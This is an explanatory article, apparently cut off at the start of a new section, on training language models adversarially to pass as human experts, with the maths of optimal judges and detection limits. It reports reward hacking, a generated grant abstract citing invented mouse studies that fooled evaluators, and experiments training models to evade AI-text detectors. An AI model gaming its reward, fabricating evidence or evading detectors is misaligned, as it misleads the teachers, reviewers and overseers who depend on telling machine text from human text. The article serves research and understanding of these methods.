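# What happens when language models are trained to be indistinguishable from human experts

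## How a model is trained to pass for an expert

Adversarial imitation trains a language model on examples of good work when nobody can write down exactly what makes the work good. One model writes, and a second model reads a mixture of that writing and real expert work and estimates which is which. The first model gets a higher reward the more its text passes for an expert's. The method is attractive because many fields have plenty of expert writing but no program that can mark an answer right or wrong. But it also produces text that people and software struggle to tell from human text, and teachers, peer reviewers and content moderators often depend on telling the two apart. It is unclear whether a model trained this way learns the expertise or only how to sound like an expert, and the answer depends a good deal on how developers set up the second model.

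### From a title to a reward

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to grant proposals. The researchers, at the San Francisco company Edison Scientific, collected the titles and abstracts of about 45,700 projects from the public records of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. They used roughly 20,000 of these projects for training. A model received only a project's title, such as "Bioinspired, Multi-Antioxidant Nanomedicine for Improved Treatment of Acute Kidney Injury", and had to write the abstract.

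The **generator** is the model that writes the abstracts, and the real NIH abstracts are the **reference answers**. A second model, the **judge**, receives the title and one abstract and must reply with a single letter, A for a real abstract or B for a generated one. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the probability the judge assigns to A is the generator's reward. The generator writes some reasoning before its abstract, but the judge never sees it. An output that breaks the required format earns a reward of zero.

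**Reinforcement learning** uses these rewards to train the generator on its own outputs, making highly rewarded ones more likely. Bou and colleagues had the generator write sixteen abstracts for each title and compared each abstract's reward with the group's average. In a simplified example with four abstracts, the judge might give rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7. The average is 0.3, so the update makes abstracts like the last one more likely and abstracts like the other three less likely. The generator receives no explanation of what was better about the last one.

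The judge then trains too. It gets the generator's latest abstracts and their real counterparts, each correctly labeled, and learns to tell them apart. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the textbook version, in which the generator and the judge take turns training while the other is held fixed. A judge that keeps learning is a **co-trained judge**. A **fixed judge** stays unchanged throughout, which takes less compute but, as later experiments show, makes it much easier to exploit. In the grant experiment, only the judge trained on the reference answers, and the generator learned about NIH abstracts during this training only through the judge's numerical scores.

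One more term enters the calculation. A generator that chases reward freely can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The generator maximizes

$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the generator in training and $\pi_0$ the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is an average over the texts that the generator now writes: for each text, take the probability the generator gives it, divide by the probability the starting model gave it, and take the logarithm. It is zero if nothing has changed. Bou and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 for the grant abstracts, so a divergence of 10 would cost 0.1 on a reward scale that ends at 1. The **KL penalty** is a brake and not much else. It makes all departures from the starting model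 expensive, good and bad alike.

The obvious alternative is **supervised fine-tuning**, which trains the generator directly on the reference answers. The model reads the title and opening of a real abstract, and training adjusts it to give more probability to the word that actually comes next. This repeats for each word in the text. The method is simple and stable, but *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) points out that the model continues an expert's sentences in training and its own in use. Finished answers also leave out the thinking that led to them, so the model can't copy that thinking.

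For tasks with checkable answers, developers can use a **verifier**, a program that tests whether an answer is correct, and reward the model when it is. For a repaired piece of software, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests, small checks that the program returns the right output for given inputs. Much of the recent progress in mathematical and coding models came from reinforcement learning on such rewards. But these rewards don't measure whether an answer looks like a human expert's. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) found that a model rewarded only for passing tests often rewrote a buggy program from scratch, while supervised fine-tuning on human repairs produced small, human-looking patches that did not reliably work. They also trained a model on an arithmetic task using only a deliberately flawed verifier, and the model learned to exploit the flaw.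 This is called **reward hacking**, earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Developers can't use a verifier for a grant abstract, because no program can test whether a hypothesis is worth five years of someone's work.

### Who wrote it, how it reads, and whether it is good

The judge's training labels record only who wrote a text. It is easy to confuse this with whether the text reads like an expert's work or whether it is good. Any other benefit one might hope for from the method depends on a link between authorship and quality, and that link is weaker than it looks.

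Take the kidney title. One generated abstract for it describes preliminary studies in which the new nanomedicine protected mice from kidney injury better than bardoxolone methyl, a drug in clinical development. There were no such studies. The generator had a title to work from. The real proposal is about something else, tiny particles made of tellurium and caffeic acid, and reports a benefit in mice from those. According to Bou and colleagues, the generated abstract fooled all five of the language models they used as evaluators and most of the human experts who read it. So a machine wrote it, it reads like an expert's work, and its main piece of evidence is invented. (As a research plan it might still be a reasonable one, which is a further matter that neither the judge nor the evaluators had to settle.)

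A system can pass for human without making sense. In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier to tell human replies in a conversation from machine ones, and measured how often various systems fooled it. A system that drew its words at random according to the model's probabilities did by far the best, fooling the classifier 37% of the time, against about 10% for the best system the researchers had trained for the purpose. Some of its replies were gibberish, including one that consisted mostly of the word "objects". The classifier had apparently learned to identify machine replies by their dullness, so it often missed the random ones, which are not dull.

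A judge asked about quality can prefer machine writing to expert writing. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), language models wrote a missing section for a selected high-quality paper, and another language model compared the result with the section the human experts wrote. When told to pick the better text, the judge preferred the machine's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the set-up. When it scored both against a rubric written in advance, the machine's version scored higher every time. Training a generator on those verdicts would move it away from expert writing, whereas training it on verdicts about authorship would bring it closer. The researchers assume that the experts are the better writers, which is plausible for selected papers, but the comparison did not test it.

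The method of Cai and colleagues shows how easily the question of which answer is better merges with the question of which one the expert wrote. Their judge compares an expert's answer with the generator's and must pick the better one or declare a tie. But the judge gets full reward for picking the expert's answer regardless of quality, so if the generator ever produced the better answer, the judge would lose reward by picking it.

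The authorship labels can be unreliable. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026), which estimates how much of the text in American grant abstracts comes from language models, used abstracts of projects that began in 2021 as its sample of human writing, because such models were not yet in wide use. Bou and colleagues had good reason to choose abstracts from 2026, since older ones might already have been in the training data of the models they used. But a language model may have helped write some of these "real" abstracts.

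Grantmakers care mostly about quality and want to see the reasons for a verdict. *SAGE* (2026), a system that helps reviewers with applications, breaks a review into 228 small checks tied to evidence in the documents. It is based on the view that a reviewer's tool is useful if people can inspect and correct its work, and that sounding like an expert matters less.

### The worry and the hope

**Surface** features are those that can change while the content stays the same, such as length, wording, format and tone. **Substance** is what makes the work good, meaning correct claims, sound reasoning and experiments that would really test the hypothesis. The worry about adversarial imitation is that the generator learns only surface features. During training, the judge uses whatever most easily separates expert text from generated text. If real abstracts are longer, the judge can rely on length,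 and the generator can then earn reward by writing more. Damani and colleagues warn that a judge that reads raw text can settle on any statistical difference, including verbosity, word choice and formatting conventions. Bou and colleagues call this outcome the natural expectation.

The same mechanism also gives a reason for hope. The real kidney abstract contains the phrase "K01 application", which refers to a type of NIH award that supports training early in a scientist's career. Suppose that real abstracts often contain such phrases and generated ones never do. The judge learns to look for the phrase, the generator starts to use it, and the phrase no longer helps the judge tell the two apart. The judge then has to find another difference, and the generator has to remove that one too. Once length, vocabulary and format match, the only differences left may be ones like whether the proposed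 aims follow from the hypothesis. On this view, the generator learns shallow features first and deeper ones later.

The argument is good, but it depends on four conditions. The judge must keep learning, or the model will stop improving once it finds a trick that works. The judge must also be capable enough to recognize weak reasoning, not just unusual reasoning. The surface differences must disappear before the training budget runs out, which nothing guarantees. Finally, the difference in substance must be detectable in the text the judge is given. An abstract about an invented mouse experiment can look exactly like one about a real experiment, and no amount of training on abstracts will teach the judge to tell them apart.

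### Detectors and how to score them

A **detector** is a tool that labels finished text as human or machine. It may be the same sort of classifier as a judge, whose score feeds back into the generator's training, but a detector's score goes to a teacher or an editor, whether or not anyone has trained a model against the detector. Some detectors build on a **style representation**, a numerical summary of a text that researchers train to be similar for texts by the same author, whatever their topic.

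The usual measure of a detector is the **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text. Suppose a detector gives three machine texts the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three human texts 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The machine text has the higher score in seven of the nine possible machine-human pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7 and 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

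A teacher using a detector with an AUROC of 0.78 still has to choose a cut-off. In this example, a teacher who treats every score above 0.5 as proof of machine writing catches two of the three machine texts and wrongly accuses one of the three human authors. With a cut-off of 0.8, the teacher wrongly accuses nobody but catches only one machine text.

Experiments with human readers more often report a **fooling rate**. The evaluator sees one real and one generated text and tries to pick the generated one. The fooling rate is the share of comparisons in which the evaluator picks the real text instead, and random guessing gives 50%. An evaluator who scored each text separately, like the detector above, and always picked the one with the higher score would have a fooling rate of 1 minus the AUROC, which is 2/9, or 22%, in the example.

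A result near chance can mean either that the text is very good or that the evaluator is very bad. To check their evaluators, Li and colleagues tested them on tasks where the correct accuracy was known. A sound evaluator should be right half the time when separating human conversations from other human conversations, and always right when separating human conversations from random strings of utterances. The evaluators they tried missed the correct figures by 15 to 23 percentage points on average, which is a large error when people compare results that differ by only a few points.

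### Where the idea came from

The two-player game dates from *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues trained one network to make images and another, the judge, to tell them from real ones. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) applied the method to behaviour, training a learner to control simulated bodies while the judge tried to tell its movements from an expert's. On the hardest task, making a humanoid walk, plain copying never got beyond 60% of the expert's performance, while the adversarial learner matched the expert even with few examples, though on a simpler reaching task copying needed fewer examples. The method was harder to apply to text, because an image generator learns from how tiny changes to pixels affect the judge's output, and a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount. Li and colleagues instead used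 reinforcement learning, with the judge's probability that a human had written the exchange as the reward. They found the training fragile. If the generator got worse and the judge began to catch everything, the generator could learn from the rewards that its replies were bad, but not what a good reply looked like, so they had to mix in real human replies. Other groups reported better sentences from similar systems but rarely checked whether the sentences were varied. When Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) measured quality and diversity together in *Language GANs Falling Short*, ordinary models trained to predict the next word beat the adversarial ones across the whole range and were far easier to train. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap, but there was little reason left to use the method on text.

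A better judge revived the approach. Wu, Li and Yu (2021), in *TextGAIL*, suspected that earlier judges had lacked the knowledge to give useful rewards, so they started theirs from RoBERTa, a model already trained on a large body of text. They then tested the trained judge on a task it had not been trained for, choosing the sensible ending for a short story. It was right 79.1% of the time, while a judge without that earlier training was right 51.2% of the time, about chance. Human readers clearly preferred the resulting generator when it had a prompt to follow, but saw no difference when it wrote freely. The models were still small, and the need for the approach came only a few years later, once reinforcement learning with verifiers had made models strong at mathematics and code and researchers were looking for rewards in other domains. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement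 Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, name the missing reward signal as the first obstacle to using reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks. By then a judge could be a language model able to follow an argument. Cai and colleagues argued that the judge should be at least as capable as the generator, and trained one model to do both jobs on number puzzles, mathematics and poetry, using only expert answers. In 2026 Damani and colleagues combined a verifier with a judge trained alongside the generator, while Bou and colleagues used no verifier and made the judge and generator separate models, so that they could enlarge the judge alone. For the grant abstracts, their judge had about seven times as many parameters as the generator.

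## What a perfect judge would reward

A judge with more parameters than the generator comes closer to the ideal judge, which makes the best possible use of the text it reads. Goodfellow and colleagues derived a short formula for that ideal judge. We can use it to calculate how much more reward a correct answer earns than a wrong one, and when the reward stops improving the generator.

### The best possible judge

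Take one grant title and consider every abstract $y$ that somebody might write for it. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the experts write $y$, and $q(y)$ the probability that the generator does. The judge reads equal numbers of texts from both and gives each one a probability $D(y)$ of coming from an expert. In training it scores $\log D(y)$ on an expert's text and $\log(1-D(y))$ on a generated one, so it loses a great deal by being confident and wrong. Its average score on one particular text is proportional to

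$$p(y)\log D(y) + q(y)\log(1-D(y)).$$

This is highest where the derivative with respect to $D(y)$ is zero, which means $p(y)/D(y) = q(y)/(1-D(y))$, and so

$$D^*(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y)+q(y)}.$$

If the experts are three times as likely as the generator to write a certain text, the best judge gives it a reward of 0.75. If both are equally likely to write it, the reward is 0.5. Even a good text earns a high reward only if the experts write it more often than the generator does.

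The generator's average reward against this judge is the sum of $q(y)D^*(y)$ over all texts. For positive $p$ and $q$, $pq/(p+q)$ is at most $(p+q)/4$, with equality only when $p = q$. The experts' probabilities and the generator's each add up to 1, so the average reward can't exceed 1/2, a limit that Damani and colleagues also derive. The generator reaches this limit only if it writes every text exactly as often as the experts do. Otherwise it writes some text too often, and an up-to-date judge will give that text a lower score. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that their original game, which had a slightly different reward, ends at the same point.

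Their proof that training reaches that point assumes that the judge finds its best response after every update and that the generator can adjust the probability of each text directly. Real networks adjust shared weights instead, and can get stuck. A perfect judge may also give little useful feedback at the start, when $p(y)$ is tiny compared with $q(y)$ for everything the generator writes and every reward is close to zero. Li and colleagues had the same trouble with their dialogue system. Also, nobody observes $p(y)$. The NIH records contain one abstract per title, so a judge has to infer from other titles what else the experts might have written.

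### Experts who are right 95% of the time

Suppose a question has a right answer, which experts give 95% of the time and the generator 70%, and their answers differ in no other way. A judge that can check correctness gives right answers a reward of 0.95/(0.95 + 0.70), or 0.58, and wrong answers 0.05/(0.05 + 0.30), or 0.14. If it had to identify the source of each answer, its best strategy would be to attribute right answers to experts and wrong ones to the generator. It would be correct for 95% of the experts' answers and 30% of the generator's, or 62.5% overall. Although this makes it a poor detector, reinforcement learning works from the difference between the two rewards, which is large at 0.43.

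As the generator improves and the judge retrains, the gap closes.

| Generator's accuracy | Reward for a right answer | Reward for a wrong answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.446 |
| 80% | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.474 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.495 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |

A judge that can't check answers has to give right and wrong ones the same reward, which is 0.5 if nothing else separates the two sources. Equal rewards don't train the generator to favor right answers, so it can stay at 70% accuracy and still get the highest possible average reward.

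Many real judges will fall somewhere in between. Suppose a judge classifies both right and wrong answers correctly 80% of the time. It then accepts 77% of the experts' answers and 62% of the generator's, and the formula gives 0.55 to the answers it accepts and 0.38 to those it rejects. On average, a right answer earns 0.52 and a wrong one 0.41. The gap has fallen from 0.43 to 0.11, so the judge's mistakes have removed three quarters of the signal. The generator can now catch up with the experts either by getting more answers right or by making its wrong answers more convincing. If the judge accepts 70% of the generator's wrong answers instead of 20%, the generator's acceptance rate rises to 77%, the same as the experts', and it earns the full reward without becoming more accurate.

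Damani and colleagues saw something like this in software repair. They trained one model on the judge's score alone, with no unit tests. The judge could read the problem, the faulty program and the proposed repair, which is enough information to determine whether the repair is correct. The generator learned to make small edits like a human programmer's, but its accuracy did not improve. The size of an edit is easy to see, but checking that it works requires tracing through the program. The judge started as a copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model as the generator, and apparently it could not do that reliably.

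### Matching only what the judge can see

The formula also covers a judge that sees only some features of each text, such as length and vocabulary. Let $z$ be those features, and let $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ be the total probabilities of texts with those features under the experts and the generator. The best judge is now $p(z)/(p(z)+q(z))$, and the argument holds with $z$ in place of $y$. The generator gets the maximum reward when $z$ has the same distribution in its texts as in the experts' texts, whatever else its texts contain. The judge that can't check answers is an example of this, with correctness missing from $z$.

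Even that assumes a judge that can use the features in any way. *Approximation and Convergence Properties of Generative Adversarial Learning* (Liu, Bousquet and Chaudhuri, 2017) proves that a judge that can only add up a fixed list of features with adjustable weights forces the generator to match only the averages of those features. If half of all real abstracts have 200 words and half have 400, a generator that always writes 300 words has the right average length and passes. A neural network is much harder to satisfy because it builds its own features, but the result extends to networks too. The generator only has to match the averages of whatever the network can compute.

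In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017), Arora, Ge and colleagues proved that a judge of limited size can't distinguish the full range of expert work from a large enough collection of memorized examples. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a judge with $N$ parameters can't detect the difference, to within a margin $\epsilon$, once the collection holds about $N/\epsilon^2$ texts. Giving the judge more expert examples doesn't help, because its size is the limit. For a judge with billions of parameters, the collection would need billions of texts, far more than all the grant applications the NIH has ever funded, so today's generators are unlikely to cheat this way. But fooling the judge doesn't prove that the generator's distribution matches the experts'. Arora and colleagues add that if human vision also works like a network of moderate size, images could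 look realistic to people even if the generator never learned the true distribution.

### How well any detector can do

The 62.5% in the example follows from a general limit. The **total variation distance** (TV) between two sources is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between their probabilities of producing a text in the set. In the example, that set is the wrong answers, which make up 30% of the generator's output and 5% of the experts', so TV is 0.25. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains that the lowest error rate any detector can achieve on an even mixture of the two sources is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{TV})$, which is 37.5% here. A detector can be error-free only if the two sources never produce the same text.

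TV also limits the AUROC. A detector's catch rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV, a fact that *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) uses as its starting point. A detector that flags a share $x$ of human texts therefore catches at most $x + \mathrm{TV}$ of the machine texts, and never more than all of them. The AUROC is the area under the curve of catch rate against false-alarm rate, and the area under this highest possible curve gives the bound that Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*:

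$$\mathrm{AUROC} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}.$$

For a TV of 0.25, the AUROC can be at most 0.72. The judge in the example reaches only 0.625 because it gives just two scores and most pairs of answers tie. Some pairs of distributions do reach the bound, so no tighter bound holds in general. At a TV of 0.2, every detector has an AUROC below 0.7, and an AUROC above 0.9 requires a TV above 0.5.

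These figures are worse for a teacher than they look. To catch 90% of machine-written essays while accusing only 1% of honest students, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89. With a TV of 0.25, a teacher who accepts the same 1% of false accusations catches at most 26% of the machine texts. In the example it would be just 6%, since the teacher could flag only one wrong answer in five. (All of this is for one text at a time. Evidence accumulates over many texts from the same source, as Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*.)

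Sadasivan and colleagues conclude that detection will get harder as language models improve, which also assumes that better models have a smaller TV from human writing. They supported this assumption with exact TV calculations for a toy language and estimates for GPT-2 models of increasing size. The assumption is reasonable for models trained only to imitate human text, but it need not hold for models trained on other rewards. Damani and colleagues trained one story-writing model on the verdicts of a language model that compared its stories with human ones. More than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. That difference alone implies a TV of about 0.4 or more, and someone who guessed the source from the tone would be right about 70% of the time.

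Adversarial training, by contrast, tries to reduce the distance directly. If it succeeds, every detector fails. But the distance may still be large when one detector fails, even if that detector is the judge used in training, because a better one might use differences that it missed.

### Why not just raise the likelihood?

Supervised fine-tuning looks like a more direct way to match the experts, as Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022) argue in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*. (GANs are generative adversarial networks, and NLP is natural language processing.) Suppose a judge finds a kind of text whose share of the generator's output exceeds its share of the experts' by a margin $a$. The three researchers prove that multiplying the generator's probability for each such text by $e^{-a}$, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1, raises the average log-probability of the expert texts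 by at least $a^2/2$. In the example, the margin for wrong answers is 0.25, and one such step cuts them from 30% of the generator's output to 25%. Repeating the step brings them towards 5%.

So whenever a judge can tell the two sources apart, there is some likelihood still to gain. The reverse is also true under mild conditions, because a model with a higher likelihood provides a way to recognize the texts of the model it improves on. On this view adversarial training is a detour to the place where supervised fine-tuning was going anyway. A later paper, *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025), strengthens the case. It proves that a model trained closely enough on next-word prediction produces passages that no recurrent network below a given size can tell from the training data, over a window of many words. (A recurrent network reads text in order and carries a limited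 memory forward.)

The equivalence requires a generator and a judge of similar power. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give an example of a generator that is too weak, a model of human ages that can only choose a maximum and make every age up to it equally likely. Maximizing likelihood sets the maximum at 119, the age of the oldest person alive when they wrote, because any lower maximum would rule that person out and reduce the likelihood to zero. But about 17% of the people the model generates are then over 100, which any judge would notice. A lower maximum would be more convincing. A more flexible model would not have to choose between likelihood and realism.

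The argument also requires that the likelihood be easy to compute, and for models that reason before they answer it is not. Such a model can reach the same answer through many different chains of reasoning, and the probability of the answer is a sum over all of them:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_r \pi(r \mid x)\,\pi(a \mid x, r),$$

where $x$ is the question, $r$ the reasoning and $a$ the answer. With only ten plausible words at each of a hundred positions, the sum has $10^{100}$ terms. Cai and colleagues start from this obstacle. They derive their adversarial method as a practical way to approach the maximum of the same likelihood, so they agree with Alvarez-Melis and colleagues about the destination. The judge reads only finished answers, and the generator is free to find whatever reasoning leads to good ones. On a set of mathematics problems, their 7-billion-parameter model was 8.2 percentage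 points more accurate than the best alternative without a verifier, and supervised fine-tuning was among the alternatives.

Likelihood can also be used to train reasoning. The model writes a chain of reasoning, and its reward is the log-probability that it then gives to the expert's answer. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) compares several versions of this method. On mathematics with short, checkable answers, it worked at least as well as rewarding correct answers. On long answers that no program could check, it did no better than supervised fine-tuning, and the reasoning shrank to almost nothing. Adding length rewards or a KL penalty to preserve the reasoning made performance worse. One likely explanation is that reasoning helps a model a lot in finding a number but very little in predicting which of many good sentences an expert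 happened to choose. A judge does not require the expert's exact words, so adversarial training has the most to offer over likelihood on these long answers.

The detour through a judge can sometimes help, even though the judge learns from the same expert texts. Passing those texts through a judge can only lose information, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They studied rewards learned from human preferences and tested several explanations for why reinforcement learning still does better. The best-supported explanation was that good work is often easier to recognize than to produce. A simple judge can then be learned quickly, and the generator only has to search among the behaviors the judge would approve. This fits number puzzles, where checking a solution takes a few seconds of arithmetic, but less obviously fits grant abstracts, since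 recognizing a good research plan may take nearly as much expertise as writing one.

### What a perfect match would still lack

Even with a perfect judge, training a generator to match experts limits it to their accuracy. Suppose that the generator in the example becomes right 99% of the time. The best judge now gives right answers 0.95/(0.95 + 0.99), or 0.49, and wrong answers 0.05/(0.05 + 0.01), or 0.83, because a wrong answer is more likely to have come from an expert. Training would push the generator back down to 95%, and towards the particular mistakes that experts make. Damani and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the judge's score by the result of a correctness test, so that wrong answers get no reward.

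A developer without such a test can sometimes do better than the experts after training by taking a majority vote among the generator's answers. If experts make their mistakes at random, a generator that matches them does too, and the majority answer among three attempts is right 99.3% of the time. But if nearly all the experts get certain questions wrong, the vote will get them wrong too. In both cases, training doesn't reward the generator for exceeding the experts.

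A perfect match would also not stop the generator from inventing experiments like the one in the kidney abstract. If 60% of real abstracts for a certain kind of project report preliminary results, a perfectly matched generator also reports them 60% of the time, without having run an experiment. If the judge never reads the reasoning, two generators that reach the same abstracts by entirely different reasoning earn the same rewards.

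Finally, $p$ and $q$ describe only answers to the kinds of prompts in the training set. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the best judge's score need not be defined for text that neither source would ever produce, and the same is true for prompts that never come up. A generator that perfectly matched NIH abstracts for medical titles would have received the same rewards in training whether it would write sensibly about a geology project or write nonsense.

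## Training against a classifier that does not change

A fixed judge saves compute, but it goes out of date as soon as the generator changes. Existing detectors make it easy to study how this affects training, because nobody updates them while the generator trains.

Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, ran this test on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-2. The model wrote two continuations of a web page's opening words, and a detector scored how human each one looked. The model was then trained to be more likely to write the higher-scoring continuation. This training used no human continuations, so anything the model learned from it about human writing came from the detector's scores.

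One of the detectors was RoBERTa-large, which OpenAI had trained to recognize the output of its early model GPT-2. Training Llama against this detector for less than a day lowered the detector's AUROC on Llama's text from 0.84 to 0.63. Llama's command of English hardly declined, as its perplexity on human web text (roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing among at each step) rose only from 8.7 to 9.0.

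Perplexity on human text measures how well a model predicts human writing, not how well it writes, so Nicks and colleagues also compared text from trained and untrained models directly. GPT-4 rated the trained model's text more fluent in 52% of cases. Human readers, who saw text from a model trained against a different detector, preferred the untrained model's version 61% of the time. Two people read each pair and disagreed on 40% of the pairs, so the loss of quality was easy to miss.

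Longer texts are normally easier for a detector to classify. Doubling the length raised the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.92 for the untrained model, but only from 0.63 to 0.67 for the trained one. The effect also carried over to other kinds of writing. Training a chat model on answers to general instructions, with no essays, lowered the detector's AUROC on essays from 0.83 to 0.43.

In a further experiment, a model was trained to write short stories of the kind a teacher might assign, against the commercial detector that had held up best. At a cut-off that wrongly flags 1% of human authors, the detector had caught 89% of the machine's stories. It caught 32% after one round of training and 23% after a second. The AUROC fell only from 0.94 to 0.85 in the first round, so it gave little indication of how many more stories the detector missed. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) found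 the same pattern after using similar training to shift the writing style of newer models. One detector that had caught 99% of machine texts at a 5% false-alarm rate caught fewer than 20% afterwards.

### More reward and worse text

How much the generator changes depends on the strength of the KL penalty. Nicks and colleagues trained three versions against RoBERTa-large, each with a different penalty strength, in a slightly different set-up from their main experiment.

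| KL penalty | Detector's AUROC | Perplexity on human text | GPT-4 prefers the trained model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| (untrained model) | 0.84 | 8.7 | – |
| Strong | 0.71 | 8.9 | 54.6% |
| Medium | 0.62 | 9.0 | 52.1% |
| Weak | 0.28 | 11.7 | 41.1% |

A little training against the detector seems to have improved the text, at least in GPT-4's view, and a lot of it made the text worse. With a weak penalty against another detector, GPTZero, the AUROC fell to 0.06 and the text became nonsense. An abstract that began with brain imaging went on to explain that two British battalions at Singapore "fell foul of Zener Cards", which are cards for testing telepathy. (The paper's figures for GPTZero don't all agree with one another, so the nonsense is better established than the exact number.)

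An AUROC of 0.06 means that in 94% of pairs the detector gave the machine's text the more human score. The machine's text is still easy to tell from human text, because reversing the detector's verdicts would give an AUROC of 0.94. By the bound that Sadasivan and colleagues proved, that requires a total variation distance of at least 0.65 between the model's text and human text. A model that wrote exactly as people do would score 0.5, so once the AUROC is below 0.5, every further gain in reward takes the generator away from human writing again.

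The mathematics of a fixed judge explains why training doesn't stop at 0.5. If the judge never changes, each text $y$ has a permanent score $D(y)$, and the generator gets the highest average reward by writing the top-scoring text every time. Only the penalty prevents this. When the reward is $D(y)$ and the penalty has strength $\beta$, the best possible generator is

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{D(y)/\beta},$$

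where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Suppose that the judge gives ordinary texts 0.4 and one strange kind of text 0.9, and that the starting model writes the strange kind once in 10,000 attempts. With $\beta = 0.25$, the formula multiplies the odds of the strange kind by $e^2$, or about 7, and it stays rare. With $\beta = 0.05$, it multiplies them by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the strange kind makes up 69% of everything the generator writes. The judge has to be wrong about only one text in 10,000 for this to happen.

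In theory a fixed judge could still be enough, if it were right about every text, including those that the starting model almost never writes. Suppose the judge is perfect for the starting model, so that $D = p/(p+\pi_0)$, where $p$ is the experts' distribution. Then $D/(1-D) = p/\pi_0$. If the reward is the logarithm of this ratio and $\beta$ is 1, the formula multiplies $\pi_0$ by $p/\pi_0$, and the best generator matches the experts' distribution exactly. But a real judge has seen few or none of the texts that the starting model almost never writes, so its scores for them are guesses, and training moves the generator toward the texts whose scores are too high.

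Training against a fixed classifier can go wrong even when the texts are not strange. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, point out that a classifier trained only to tell the starting model's texts from the experts' can keep rewarding features that no longer separate the generator from the experts. If experts write 300 words and the starting model writes 200, the classifier may learn that longer texts come from experts. This is useful until the generator reaches 300 words, but after that the classifier may well score a 600-word text even higher.

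Researchers call this **over-optimization**. The review *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the standard account to Gao and colleagues, who found that the gap between a fixed reward model's score and true quality grows with the amount of optimization, predictably enough to fit a formula. Quality usually rises with the score at first and then falls. GPT-4's preferences in the table follow this pattern fairly well.

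Not every flawed judge produces that curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that differs from true quality by a constant. This makes every score wrong but still ranks the texts correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring ones does no harm. A judge's errors matter when they favor texts that the generator can learn to write.

### Beating one detector and fooling the others

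Nicks and colleagues tested each trained model against a set of detectors. The models that most completely evaded the detector they were trained against were the worst at evading the others. If a model had learned to write more like a human, its text should have been harder for all the detectors to identify.

One of these models was trained against a detector that measures how probable a text is according to the language model. Machine text tends to be more probable because models generate probable words. This detector was the weakest of six open-source detectors, with an AUROC of 0.69 before training. Training lowered its AUROC to 0.32, but the median for the six only fell from 0.80 to 0.74, and RoBERTa-large got slightly better at detecting the model's text. Another model was trained against a commercial detector that started at 0.53, hardly better than guessing. Training lowered the AUROC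 to 0.20, but the median for a second set of five detectors, most of them commercial, rose from 0.75 to 0.78.

The best commercial detector was much harder to beat. Its AUROC was 0.99 before training and still 0.62 afterward, but the median for the same five detectors also fell to 0.62. Training against RoBERTa-large lowered the open-source median from 0.80 to 0.65.

Nicks and colleagues conclude that a detector is strong if it is hard to train against, and that a strong detector relies on features that any accurate detector would use. A weak detector may depend on a single quirk, which a model can remove without changing much else. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on only a few models, and one of them doesn't fit. That model brought the detector it trained against down to 0.47 and still had the lowest median of all, at 0.53. The medians also include the detector that each model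 trained against, so they slightly overstate the transfer.

The median also hides a difference between types of detector. Training against RoBERTa-large also lowered the AUROC of a smaller detector of the same type, from 0.78 to 0.55. But the AUROCs stayed at 0.81 and 0.83 for two detectors that reword a passage slightly and measure how much its probability changes. So the model had lost the features that one family of detectors relied on, but was still as easy to catch with detectors that relied on other features. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) makes a similar argument about detectors based on writing style.

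### Longer answers and more oysters

Nobody designed these detectors to be a training reward. In two later studies, researchers set up a judge to serve as the reward and kept it fixed, to compare it with a judge that kept learning.

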